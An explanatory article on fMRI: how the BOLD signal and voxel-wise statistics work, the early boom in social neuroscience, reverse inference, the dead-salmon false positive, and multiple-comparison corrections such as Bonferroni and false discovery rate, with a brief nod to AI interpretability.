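# The early fMRI boom, its statistical reckoning, and the parallel with AI interpretability

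## What does fMRI measure, and how is a brain map made from it?

Researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to find out which parts of a person's brain change their activity during a task, such as looking at faces, doing sums or tapping a finger. The person does the task while lying in a scanner, without surgery. The scanner measures small changes in the oxygen content of blood near nerve cells. Researchers infer the cells' activity from these changes, because the scanner does not detect their firing directly.

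Human fMRI began in the early 1990s. *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* (Lindquist, 2008) described it as the dominant technique in brain imaging, used in psychology, economics and political science as well as neuroscience. Between 2009 and 2016, three critiques showed that common ways of analysing the scans could turn noise into findings and make weak relationships look strong. The critiques are also relevant to AI interpretability, where researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying its internal activity. Researchers in both fields take many measurements from inside a complicated system and pick out the few that seem to matter.

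### From nerve cells to blood

An MRI scanner is a large magnet, typically of 1.5 to 7 tesla, that lines up hydrogen nuclei in the head. A radio pulse tips the nuclei over, and as they return to their old positions they induce a current in a coil, which is the raw signal. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. It weakens the signal around it only when it carries no oxygen, so the image is slightly brighter where the blood holds more oxygen. Researchers call this the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

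Active brain tissue looks brighter in fMRI. Fresh blood flows into the active region and brings more oxygen than the cells use, so the concentration of deoxygenated haemoglobin falls. *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* (Himmelberg, Gardner and Winawer, 2022) recounts that the pioneers of the method, after their work on rodents, speculated that active tissue would look darker because it uses more oxygen, and that the first human experiments showed the opposite. *Intrinsic signal changes accompanying sensory stimulation* (Ogawa, Tank and colleagues, 1992), which reports one of those experiments, found that visual stimulation raised the signal in the primary visual cortex by 5 to 20 percent.

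In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured the parts of this chain separately while volunteers did arithmetic. Where the BOLD signal rose, blood flow increased by 6.5 percent, oxygen consumption by 3.1 percent, and the BOLD signal itself by only 0.37 percent. A change that small is easily lost in the noise of a scan, which is why fMRI relies heavily on statistics.

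The signal is also slow compared with the neural events behind it, which take tens of milliseconds. According to Lindquist, it starts to rise about 2 seconds after the nerve cells become active, peaks 5 to 8 seconds after their activity peaks, and then dips below its starting level for roughly 10 seconds. This curve is called the haemodynamic response. The signal also spreads out in space, so activity at a single point in the primary visual cortex produces a BOLD response about 3.5 millimetres wide.

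In the visual system, the BOLD signal follows the firing of nerve cells fairly well. Himmelberg and colleagues describe studies that varied the contrast of a picture and compared human BOLD responses with electrode recordings from the same visual area in monkeys. The BOLD signal rose in proportion to the cells' firing rate. But Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, reports experiments that recorded both signals in the same monkeys and found that the BOLD signal reflected a region's input and internal processing more than its output. In some cases, the BOLD response was undiminished even though the cells had stopped firing. Inhibition also uses energy, so a region that fMRI shows as "activated" may be one where cells are inhibiting each other.

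Epp and colleagues made the stronger claim that oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction to the BOLD signal in about 40 percent of the places where the signal changed significantly. A reanalysis of their data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, disputes this. The estimates of oxygen consumption varied so much between people that the reanalysis could not establish a direction of change in 77.2 percent of those places. Where it could, a rising BOLD signal mostly went with rising consumption. A rise therefore still looks like decent evidence of increased activity, but a fall is harder to interpret. Studies of the visual cortex have traced some falls to reduced neural activity, yet in the arithmetic task none of the nine regions with a falling BOLD signal showed a significant drop in oxygen consumption.

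### Sixteen people tapping their fingers

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which parts of the brain are involved in finger tapping. It recruits sixteen volunteers, a typical number for the period (Lindquist gives a range of 10 to 40). Each volunteer taps for 30 seconds and then rests for 30 seconds, eight times. The alternation matters because the scanner's signal drifts slowly. If the volunteers did all their tapping first and then all their resting, the drift could be mistaken for an effect of the tapping.

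The rest periods are there for comparison. Vul, Harris and colleagues point out in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* that almost any task engages most of the brain, because the person has to see the instructions, stay awake and press a button. Researchers therefore analyse a contrast, the difference in signal between two conditions. The choice of conditions limits what the result can mean. Subtracting the signal at rest from the signal during tapping leaves everything that differs between the two, including the effort of keeping time. Subtracting left-hand tapping from right-hand tapping would cancel much of that and leave what is specific to each hand.

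While the volunteer taps and rests, the scanner records the whole brain about once every 2 seconds. Each recording is a block of 64 × 64 × 30 small boxes, or 122,880 in all, and each box measures about 3 × 3 × 5 millimetres. These boxes are voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. Depending on the scanner's settings, a volume can hold anywhere from 40,000 to 500,000 of them. A voxel gives a single number per recording, and that number pools the effects of a large population of nerve cells. Eight minutes of scanning yields 240 recordings, so the laboratory ends up with a time series of 240 numbers for each voxel and some 29 million numbers per person. (Many of those voxels lie outside the brain, and the analysis drops them.)

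The data need cleaning before anyone can test them. Software first corrects for head movement. If the head shifts by a few millimetres, a voxel now covers neighbouring tissue, and its signal jumps for reasons unrelated to tapping. The software treats the head as a rigid object and searches for the three shifts and three rotations that best align each recording with a reference image.

The next step is to align each person's brain images to a standard template. Brains differ in size and shape, and a comparison across people only makes sense if voxel number 50,000 sits in roughly the same structure in everyone. The software stretches and squeezes each image to fit the template, though the fit is never exact.

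The third step is smoothing. The software replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights fall off with distance along a bell-shaped curve, usually 4 to 12 millimetres wide at half its height. Averaging cancels some random noise and blurs away anatomical differences that the alignment missed. It also satisfies an assumption behind some of the later statistical methods. However, smoothing loses detail. Activity in a small structure can appear in the wrong place or vanish, and neighbouring voxels become more alike because their averages include some of the same data.

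### A regression at every voxel

The laboratory knows when each volunteer was tapping, and it knows the usual shape of the haemodynamic response. Combining the two gives a prediction, $x(t)$, of how the signal in a tapping-related voxel should rise and fall over the eight minutes: the on–off pattern of the task, delayed by several seconds and with its corners rounded. The analysis then fits this model to the voxel's actual time series $y(t)$:

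$$y(t) = \text{baseline} + \text{drift}(t) + \beta\, x(t) + \text{noise}(t)$$

This regression finds the value of $\beta$ that brings the predicted curve closest to the data. A $\beta$ near zero means that the voxel's signal did not follow the tapping, and a large positive $\beta$ means that the signal rose and fell with the tapping. A study with two tasks has two predicted curves and two values, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, and the contrast is $\beta_A - \beta_B$. Here rest is the baseline, so the contrast is $\beta$ itself. Dividing the contrast by its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from noise alone, gives a t-statistic.

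The software repeats the procedure for each voxel separately, ignoring its neighbours. Lindquist calls this "somewhat surprising", since activity clearly occurs in patches, but modelling all the voxels at once would take too much computing.

A relative of $\beta$ appears throughout the fMRI literature. The correlation coefficient, $r$, expresses how closely two sets of numbers move together along a straight line:

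$$r = \frac{\text{covariance of the two measures}}{\text{product of their standard deviations}}$$

The correlation coefficient $r$ runs from −1 (one measure falls in exact step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1 (they rise in exact step). Researchers often compute it across people, with one point per person, for example to see whether volunteers with a larger contrast in some region also score higher on an anxiety questionnaire. Noise in either measure tends to pull $r$ towards zero, so the reliability of the two measures limits how high a correlation researchers can expect.

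### Chance, and the cutoff

Nearly every voxel will show some difference between tapping and rest, because noise almost never averages out to exactly zero. The analysis has to separate differences that noise could easily produce from those it would seldom produce. It starts from the null hypothesis that there is no true difference in that voxel. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A p-value of 0.001 means that noise alone would produce a result this extreme once in a thousand tries. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

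Researchers then choose a threshold for the p-value, or for the corresponding t-statistic, and call a voxel "significant" if it passes. With a hundred thousand voxels to test, the threshold also has to account for the number of tests.

### One brain or a population

The meaning of a significant result depends on which noise the test compares the effect with. In an analysis of one volunteer, the test compares the effect with the variation from scan to scan in that volunteer's brain. If the result is significant, the laboratory can say that this person's motor cortex responded to tapping. Scanning the same person for another hour would strengthen the evidence, but only about that person.

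A claim about people in general has to account for the variation between people. The usual procedure has two stages, and *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) credits the software package Statistical Parametric Mapping (SPM) with making it popular. In the first stage, the software runs the regressions for each volunteer and keeps one contrast map per person. In the second stage, it tests the sixteen contrast values at each voxel. The sample size for this test is sixteen, because the 240 recordings per person no longer count as separate pieces of evidence.

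The simplest test at this stage is the one-sample t-test, for which the null hypothesis is that the average contrast in the population is zero:

$$t = \frac{\text{mean of the contrast values}}{\text{standard deviation} / \sqrt{\text{number of people}}}$$

If the signal in one voxel rose by 0.3 percent on average across the sixteen people, with a standard deviation of 0.4, then $t = 0.3 / (0.4/4) = 3$. If the laboratory is looking only for increases, the p-value is a little under 0.005. If instead one volunteer shows a rise of 4.8 percent and the other fifteen show none, the average is still 0.3 percent, but the group $t$ drops to 1, even though a test on that one volunteer alone might be highly significant. The group $t$ would be 1 however large that single response was.

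A two-sample t-test compares two groups of people, such as patients and healthy controls. Its null hypothesis is that the two populations have the same average contrast, and its t-statistic is the difference between the group means divided by the standard error of that difference. The t-statistic can therefore be zero even when both groups respond strongly to the task.

Either test can miss a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a true effect of a given size. Suppose that tapping truly raises the signal in a voxel by 0.3 percent on average, with the same spread of 0.4 between people, and that the laboratory sets its cutoff at $p < 0.001$. The test would detect the effect about three times in ten with sixteen volunteers and about eight times in ten with thirty-two. Power rises with the number of people and the size of the effect, and falls with noise and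 a stricter cutoff.

A voxel that fails the significance test may be inactive, or the study may have been too small to detect its activity. A reviewer of *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* raised this objection to the reanalysis. Oxygen consumption may really have stayed the same in many of the 77.2 percent of voxels without a significant change, and the test could not distinguish these from voxels where it lacked the power to find a change.

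### What the colours show

To produce the final picture, the software discards every voxel below the threshold, colours the rest by t-statistic, usually from red to yellow, and lays the result over a grey image of a brain, taken from a separate anatomical scan at much higher resolution. Researchers still use this method. *Functional Connectivity Between Human Motor and Somatosensory Areas*, a finger-tapping study from 2026, uses blocks of tapping, a standard response curve, a regression at each voxel and a thresholded map of t-statistics over each person's anatomy.

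The result is a chart of test results above a cutoff, though it looks like a photograph of a brain with a few parts lit up. The colours show the strength of the statistical evidence, which depends on how consistent an effect is as well as how big it is. Among the sixteen volunteers, a rise of 0.1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.08 gives a $t$ of 5, and it would appear brighter than the 0.3 percent rise with its $t$ of 3. At a cutoff of $p < 0.001$, which requires a $t$ of about 3.73, the larger rise would not appear at all. The edges of a coloured patch also depend on the cutoff. A voxel with a $t$ of 3.8 is coloured while a nearly identical neighbour at 3.7 is not, and a stricter cutoff would shrink the patch without any change in the data.

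Grey areas on the map may still be involved in the task. In *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*, Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues (2008) explain that a significant result in one region means that the data refuted the null hypothesis there and failed to refute it elsewhere. They warn that this does not make the region the only one involved, or even the one most strongly involved. They ask authors to state in the caption which statistic the colours represent, what threshold they applied and whose anatomy is shown underneath. They also encourage authors to release the map without a threshold, so that readers can see the effects that fell below it.

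## Why did brain imaging attract so much enthusiasm?

Human fMRI grew from a handful of experiments in the early 1990s into a literature large enough to analyze statistically. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) used the BrainMap database, which then held 3,222 comparisons between conditions from 749 published papers. A later database, presented in Poldrack's slides, held 5,809 fMRI papers from 17 journals. Neither database was complete, so both figures understate the size of the field.

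In 2009, Vul and colleagues recalled that brain imaging studies of emotion, personality and social life had scarcely existed ten years earlier. By 2009 the area had new journals, including *Social Neuroscience* and *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*, new funding initiatives, heavy press coverage and many papers in *Science* and *Nature*. Interest in the brain also spread to fields that don't do brain imaging. Law reviews published more than 200 articles that discussed neuroscience in 2009 alone, according to *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*.

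### What the scanner made possible

Before fMRI, researchers had few ways to observe activity in a living human brain. Electrodes inside the brain require surgery, and positron emission tomography, the main earlier method of mapping activity, requires a radioactive tracer. fMRI requires neither, so a laboratory can scan healthy volunteers repeatedly.

The results also agreed with older evidence where researchers could check. In the nineteenth century, the surgeon Paul Broca linked loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. In the BrainMap data, 19 percent of language comparisons showed activity in part of that area, against 8 percent of other comparisons.

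Human fMRI studies had found a patch of the temporal lobe, the fusiform face area, that seemed to respond selectively to faces. *Growing Pains for fMRI* (Miller, 2008) describes a more direct check, in which the Harvard neuroscientist Roger Tootell and colleagues put microelectrodes into the equivalent patch in monkeys and found that 97 percent of the neurons there preferred faces. But later scans by Tootell's group suggested that neurons in the neighbouring "place" region respond to edges rather than to places as such.

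Researchers also found ways to extract more information from the same scans. A standard analysis averages neighbouring voxels, while a pattern classifier, a machine learning tool, keeps them separate and learns which combination of values goes with which stimulus. In 2005 two teams used this method to identify the orientation of the lines a person was looking at. Many had thought that impossible, because the columns of cells that respond most to a given orientation are narrower than a voxel.

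Rajeev Raizada of Dartmouth College applied a classifier to brain responses to the sounds /ra/ and /la/, which most native Japanese speakers cannot tell apart. Ten English speakers had distinct patterns of activity for the two sounds in the right primary auditory cortex, and ten Japanese speakers did not. The overall level of activity was similar for both sounds, so an ordinary contrast would have missed the difference.

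### A game of catch

Experimenters can control the physical properties of faces and speech sounds. Feelings are harder to study, but they drew far more public attention. In *Does Rejection Hurt?*, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003) used an experiment to ask whether the "pain" of rejection is more than a figure of speech.

Thirteen volunteers lay in the scanner and played Cyberball, a computer game of catch. They believed that the other two players were people in scanners of their own, but a program controlled both. There were three scans:

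- In the first, the volunteer could only watch, supposedly because of a technical fault.
- In the second, the volunteer joined the game.
- In the third, the volunteer received seven throws, and then the other two players kept the ball to themselves for about 45 more.

Afterwards the volunteers rated how distressed they had felt during the third scan.

In the main comparison, the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was more active during exclusion than during inclusion. Volunteers with a larger difference there also reported more distress, with a correlation of 0.88 at one location and 0.75 at another. Volunteers with more activity in a region of the right prefrontal cortex reported less distress, with a correlation of −0.68. Earlier studies had linked the anterior cingulate to the unpleasantness of physical pain and the prefrontal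 region to its control. Eisenberger and colleagues concluded that social and physical pain "share a common neuroanatomical basis".

People liked this experiment because it seemed to find a basis in the brain for the everyday phrase "hurt feelings". Eisenberger told the trade reporter Smith (2003) that some people may "just have a more sensitive system", and suggested that similar experiments could help researchers understand chronic pain. By January 2009, 220 articles had cited the paper.

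The size of the correlation mattered too. Squaring $r$ gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Here $0.88^2 \approx 0.77$, so activity at one spot in the brain appeared to account for about three quarters of the differences in distress. In an interview with Lehrer, in *Voodoo Correlations*, Edward Vul argued that papers like these reached prominent journals because their large effects impressed editors, and that an effect of that size would indeed be a breakthrough if it were real. (Vul and colleagues went on to show that a common way of computing such correlations inflates them.)

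However, the correlation alone is not enough to support the conclusion about pain. Nobody in the experiment felt physical pain, so the comparison relied on other studies. The anterior cingulate also responds when people pay attention or face a conflict between two responses. Eisenberger and colleagues thought attention was an unlikely explanation, partly because playing should demand more attention than watching, but the region was more active when volunteers watched the first game than when they played.

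That result also fits poorly with the pain account. In the first scan, the volunteers thought a technical fault was keeping them out of the game, so they had little reason to feel rejected. To preserve the cover story, the researchers did not ask them about distress then. The researchers suggested that the region reacts to the mere appearance of exclusion. But both contrasts compare a scan in which the volunteers mostly watched with one in which they played, and this difference might account for some of the activity.

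### From an active region back to a mental state

Suppose a laboratory causes people pain and finds that this tends to activate a particular brain region. A reverse inference would conclude that a person whose region is active must be in something like pain. This is a logical fallacy, because something other than pain may have activated the region.

Poldrack's 2006 paper treats reverse inference as a question of probability. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a mental process took place, given that a region was active, is

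$$P(\text{process} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{process})\,P(\text{process})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{process})\,P(\text{process}) + P(\text{active} \mid \text{no process})\,P(\text{no process})}$$

$P(\text{process})$ is the prior, the probability a researcher would assign to the process before seeing the scan. The rest depends on selectivity, which is how much more often the region is active with the process than without it.

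Poldrack estimated selectivity for a famous case, the inference from activity in Broca's area to language. The BrainMap comparisons divided as follows, for a cube 20 millimetres wide in that area:

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (0.191) and in 199 of 2,353 others (0.085). If the prior is 0.5, the formula gives

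$$\frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

The scan raises the odds from even to about 2.3 to 1. This multiplier is called the Bayes factor, and by a common convention a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. If the prior probability is 0.1, the same activity raises it only to about 0.2. Yet this is one of the best-known links between a brain region and a function in neuroscience. More of the activations in the table came from comparisons unrelated to language than from language comparisons.

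These numbers are rough. The database's categories are coarse, and a task filed under "memory" may well involve silent speech. Selectivity also depends on the size of the region. The Bayes factor is 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one, and researchers who write "Broca's area" often mean a region closer to the larger size.

Poldrack did not want researchers to give up reverse inference. *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*, an earlier article by Poldrack and Wagner, had recommended it as a way for imaging to inform psychological theory, at least for well-understood regions. Other evidence can raise the prior probability that a particular mental process is involved. In a well-known study of moral dilemmas, researchers inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas engage emotion more than others. They also found that people took longer to approve of acts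 such as pushing a person off a bridge to save several others. The slower responses fit the idea of an emotional conflict, and interpreting them does not require knowing what any brain region does. Poldrack complained that researchers, Poldrack included, often used reverse inference to explain unexpected activity after the fact, without asking how selective the region was.

### Twenty swing voters

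On 11 November 2007 the *New York Times* printed *This Is Your Brain on Politics*, an article that relied on reverse inference almost throughout. Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues (2007) had scanned ten men and ten women who were open to voting for either party in the next presidential election. Some of the researchers worked at FKF Applied Research, a company that sold fMRI-based marketing studies. The volunteers looked at photographs of the candidates, watched extracts from their speeches and then saw the photographs again. They rated the candidates before and after the scan.

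Pictures of Mitt Romney produced activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, and the article called this "voter anxiety". Pictures of Hillary Clinton produced activity in the anterior cingulate of voters who disliked her. Iacoboni and colleagues took this to mean that these voters were fighting unacknowledged impulses to like her. Four years earlier, researchers had interpreted activity in the same region as the distress of rejection. Either interpretation may be right, but we can't tell which from the activity alone.

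The authors also gave more weight to the scans than to the voters' own answers. Photographs of Fred Thompson activated regions that the authors associated with empathy. The voters' questionnaires showed no such connection to Thompson, yet the authors suggested that he might gain an advantage as people saw more of him. It is hard to say what result would have counted against this kind of interpretation.

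Three days later the newspaper printed *Politics and the Brain* (Aron, Badre and colleagues, 2007), a reply from 17 cognitive neuroscientists. They objected that most brain regions take part in many mental states, and that the amygdala also responds to arousal and positive emotions. They added that the study had apparently not gone through peer review and that the article gave too little detail for anyone to evaluate it.

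Marco Iacoboni called the criticism hypocritical, because most of the critics made reverse inferences themselves. Poldrack, who had drafted the letter, told Miller that this was true and that the field had to deal with it. One remedy would be to use pattern classifiers: researchers could record the brain activity patterns that spiders, snakes and hypodermic needles produce, then test whether Romney's photograph produces a matching one. This would still be an inference from brain to mind, but researchers could measure its error rate. The article had also reported that Barack Obama and John McCain, who by June 2008 were the two men competing for the presidency, provoked no powerful reactions and had "work to do".

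### Do pictures of brains persuade people?

Many commentators blamed the pictures for the public's credulity. *How to Do Voodoo with Functional Neuroimaging* (Borck, 2014) quotes a *New Scientist* editorial that referred to "endless technicolor images" and feelings that seemed to be becoming objective at last.

Experiments supported this view. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 students short news articles about invented studies with bad reasoning. One article argued that watching television improves arithmetic because both activate the temporal lobes. Students found the reasoning more convincing when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. In a second experiment, 128 students rated articles with brain images above articles with a less recognisable coloured map of activity, though this difference ($t$ = 1.85) was significant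 at the usual 0.05 level only in a one-sided test. In a third, 108 students read a real BBC article about lie detection and agreed with its conclusion more when it included a brain image. All three effects were fairly small.

They were also hard to repeat. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), Michael, Newman and colleagues repeated the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people. Only one of the ten results was significant (p = 0.048). When they pooled their data with the original, a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original experiment. Gruber and Dickerson had also found no strong effect of images in *Persuasive images in popular science* (2012), and Munoz (2013) reported the same outcome from three experiments by Cayce Hook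 and Martha Farah.

Text about the brain seems to improve people's ratings of explanations more than brain images do. Michael and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which readers judged bad explanations of psychological findings, some padded with irrelevant neuroscience. The irrelevant neuroscience raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* describes a 2015 experiment that tested text and images together. Irrelevant neuroscience text improved people's ratings, and adding a brain image made no further difference.

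The effect of adding irrelevant neuroscience to a written explanation varies with the reader. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study of 430 people, in which the added neuroscience helped an explanation mostly among people with less expertise. The paper's classroom data, from 887 biology and biochemistry students who each rated one version of a single explanation, partly showed the opposite. A good explanation scored 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2 without the extra neuroscience and 0.28 with it.

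The coloured maps therefore look like a poor explanation for the boom, at least among ordinary readers. The experiments did not test how journal editors or funders decide what to publish and support. If expertise protects people from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, Vul's explanation seems more likely for editors and funders: the studies addressed questions everyone cares about and reported very large effects.

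## How did a dead salmon come to show brain activity?

In 2005, researchers at Dartmouth College needed a test object while developing scanning protocols. Laboratories usually use a balloon of mineral oil. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* recounts that this group wanted an object with several clearly different kinds of tissue, and that a pumpkin and a dead game hen had not met their needs. So Craig Bennett bought a whole Atlantic salmon, and it was in the scanner an hour later.

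The group put the fish through a full experiment, including a task meant for human volunteers, and then set the data aside. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett returned to the scan in 2008 while preparing a presentation on false positives, and the analysis showed activity in the salmon's brain. Bennett's team presented the result at a conference in June 2009, although most reviewers had thought the submission was a prank. A journal published the full paper in 2010.

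### Forty-eight photographs

Bennett, Baird and colleagues, in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, describe the experiment in the style of an ordinary methods section. The salmon was 18 inches long, weighed 3.8 pounds and "was not alive at the time of scanning". The researchers showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what each person must have been feeling. The photographs came in 12 blocks of four. Each block lasted 10 seconds, with 12 seconds of rest after it. The scanner recorded 140 volumes, one every 2.5 seconds. (Bennett and colleagues' 2009 poster describes 15 photographs of 10 seconds each, which fits the length of the scan better. The difference doesn't affect the argument.)

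The researchers analysed the scan in the usual way, with a smoothing width of 8 millimetres and a correction for head movement, which was "exceptionally low". They tested where the signal was stronger while the salmon was shown photographs than during rest. A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels.

The map showed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column. Bennett and colleagues wrote that they had either made "a rather amazing discovery in terms of post-mortem ichthyological cognition" or done something wrong with the statistics. They then repeated the test with two standard corrections for the number of voxels. No activity remained, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate from the usual 0.05 to 0.25.

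### A hundred and thirty thousand chances

The signal in a dead fish still fluctuates because the scanner is noisy. In most voxels, the fluctuations are unrelated to the timing of the photographs. But among thousands of voxels, a few will by chance have a signal that rises when the photographs appear and falls when they disappear. In the regression, these look the same as voxels that respond to the task.

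A typical scan of a person has about 130,000 voxels. If each were an independent test, a cutoff of 0.001 would produce about $130{,}000 \times 0.001 = 130$ false positives from noise alone, or about 60 if we counted only the 60,000 or so voxels inside the brain. The poster gives a smaller search volume for the salmon, 8,064 voxels, so we would expect about 8 false positives, and the researchers found 16.

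This is the multiple comparisons problem. Statisticians measure it with the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a whole set of tests. For $m$ independent tests at a cutoff of $\alpha$, with no true effects, it is

$$\text{familywise error rate} = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, the chance of at least one false positive reaches one half at 693 independent tests. At 8,064 tests it is 99.97 percent, so a map of the salmon with no active voxels would have been surprising.

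The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate the researcher will accept by the number of tests:

$$\text{cutoff for each voxel} = \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. With $m$ tests at $\alpha/m$ each, that sum is $\alpha$, so the correction works whether or not the tests are independent. For 130,000 voxels and a familywise error rate of 0.05, the cutoff is about 0.0000004.

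A cutoff this strict misses a lot of real activity. For the sixteen finger-tapping volunteers, it raises the required $t$ from 3.73, the value for $p < 0.001$, to about 8.1. Their average rise of 0.3 percent would almost never reach that threshold.

### Why neighbouring voxels are not separate tests

The Bonferroni cutoff is stricter than necessary for brain scans because neighbouring voxels carry much of the same information. Smoothing is the main cause of this overlap, but each voxel also picks up some signal from surrounding tissue, and realigning the images mixes adjacent values.

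Matthew Brett's 1999 tutorial, *Thresholding with Random Field Theory*, shows the effect with an image of 128 × 128 random numbers. The image has 16,384 independent values, so the Bonferroni cutoff is a z-score of 4.52 (a z-score works like a $t$ from a very large sample). Brett divides the image into squares of 8 × 8 pixels and replaces every number with the average of its square, rescaled to restore the original spread. The image still has 16,384 pixels but only 256 independent values, so the correct cutoff falls to 3.55.

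The averaging doesn't change the expected number of false positives, which is about 16 pixels in both images at a cutoff of 0.001. But in the averaged image, all 64 pixels of a square pass or fail together. About three in four such images have no false positives, and the rest have one or more solid blocks of 64. Smoothed noise in a brain scan behaves similarly, though with soft edges. False positives therefore tend to form patches that look like real activity, and a three-voxel minimum removes fewer of them than one might expect.

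Imaging packages use random field theory because real smoothing doesn't divide an image into separate squares that can be counted. The theory predicts how many separate blobs will rise above a given cutoff, on average, in pure noise of a given smoothness. When that number is well below one, it is close to the probability of seeing any blob. For a smoothed version of Brett's image, the theory predicts 0.3 blobs above a z-score of 3.5 and 0.06 above 4, and the cutoff for a 5 percent familywise error rate is 4.06. In a real scan that Brett analysed, the 238,187 voxels inside the brain amounted to only 443 blocks the size of the smoothing. Bennett and colleagues used this method to correct the salmon data for familywise error.

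### Tolerating a few errors

Even a well-calibrated familywise correction guards against a single false positive anywhere in the brain. Researchers who expect hundreds of active voxels may not mind if a handful are wrong. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling the proportion of errors instead. If $R$ is the number of results declared significant and $V$ is the number of those that are false, then

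$$\text{false discovery rate} = E\left[\frac{V}{R}\right]$$

where $E$ means the average over many repetitions of the study, and the ratio counts as zero when nothing is significant. A rate of 0.05 means that on average no more than 5 percent of the discoveries are false. The share in any one map can be higher.

To keep the rate at a chosen level $q$, their procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $i$ with $\frac{i}{m}q$. It finds the largest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and declares that result and every result above it in the list significant. Here it is for ten invented p-values and $q = 0.05$:

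| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.270 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | no |

The fifth result is the last one whose p-value is within its limit, so the first five are significant, including the fourth, even though its p-value is above its own limit. Six results would have been significant at an uncorrected cutoff of 0.05, and only two at the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.005.

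The limits are based on an estimate of the share of discoveries that are false. If the researcher accepts every result up to $p = 0.024$, ten tests of pure noise would produce at most $10 \times 0.024 = 0.24$ false positives on average, which is 4.8 percent of the five discoveries. Accepting the sixth result would raise the estimate to $10 \times 0.041 / 6$, or 6.8 percent.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied the procedure to a published trial that had compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes without any correction. The Bonferroni correction left three significant differences, in allergic reactions and bleeding. The new procedure kept those three and added a fourth, a lower death rate with one of the treatments ($p = 0.0095$).

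They proved their result for independent tests. Tests at different voxels are not independent, but Benjamini and Yekutieli later extended the result to some kinds of dependence. Bonferroni and similar procedures were often too insensitive to be useful in brain imaging, so Genovese, Lazar and Nichols brought the method to the field in 2002 in *Thresholding of statistical maps in functional neuroimaging using the false discovery rate*.

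No voxel in a dead salmon has a true effect, so $V/R$, the proportion of discoveries that are false, is 1 whenever the map shows any activity. The false discovery rate therefore equals the chance of at least one false positive, which is why the more permissive correction can still leave the salmon's map blank.

### How many papers corrected?

All the major software packages already offered these corrections. To see how many researchers used them, Bennett and colleagues went through the 2008 issues of five journals and counted the papers that had run a standard regression analysis:

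| Journal | Papers | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Brain Mapping* | 57 | 43 | 75% |
| *NeuroImage* | 260 | 193 | 74% |
| *Cerebral Cortex* | 80 | 54 | 68% |
| *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* | 68 | 42 | 62% |
| *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* | 25 | 15 | 60% |

Together that is 347 of 490 papers, or 71 percent. The figure for *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* is based on only 25 papers. The share was much lower at one conference poster session (9 of 42). Bennett and colleagues also complained that some researchers corrected some contrasts but not others, depending on the results. They suspected that people were reluctant to lose their findings.

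In *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009) cite an earlier comparison of methods in which 3 of 11 imaging studies had no significant voxels left after a familywise correction. They took this as a sign that some published results consist entirely of false positives. That is plausible, but the three studies may also have been too small to detect real effects.

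### The case for lenient thresholds

Matthew Lieberman, a co-author of the Cyberball study of rejection, and William Cunningham argued that the field was already worrying too much about false positives. In *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research* (2009), they pointed out that stricter thresholds make researchers miss more true effects, especially small ones. This favours research on seeing and moving, where effects tend to be larger, over research on complex thought and emotion.

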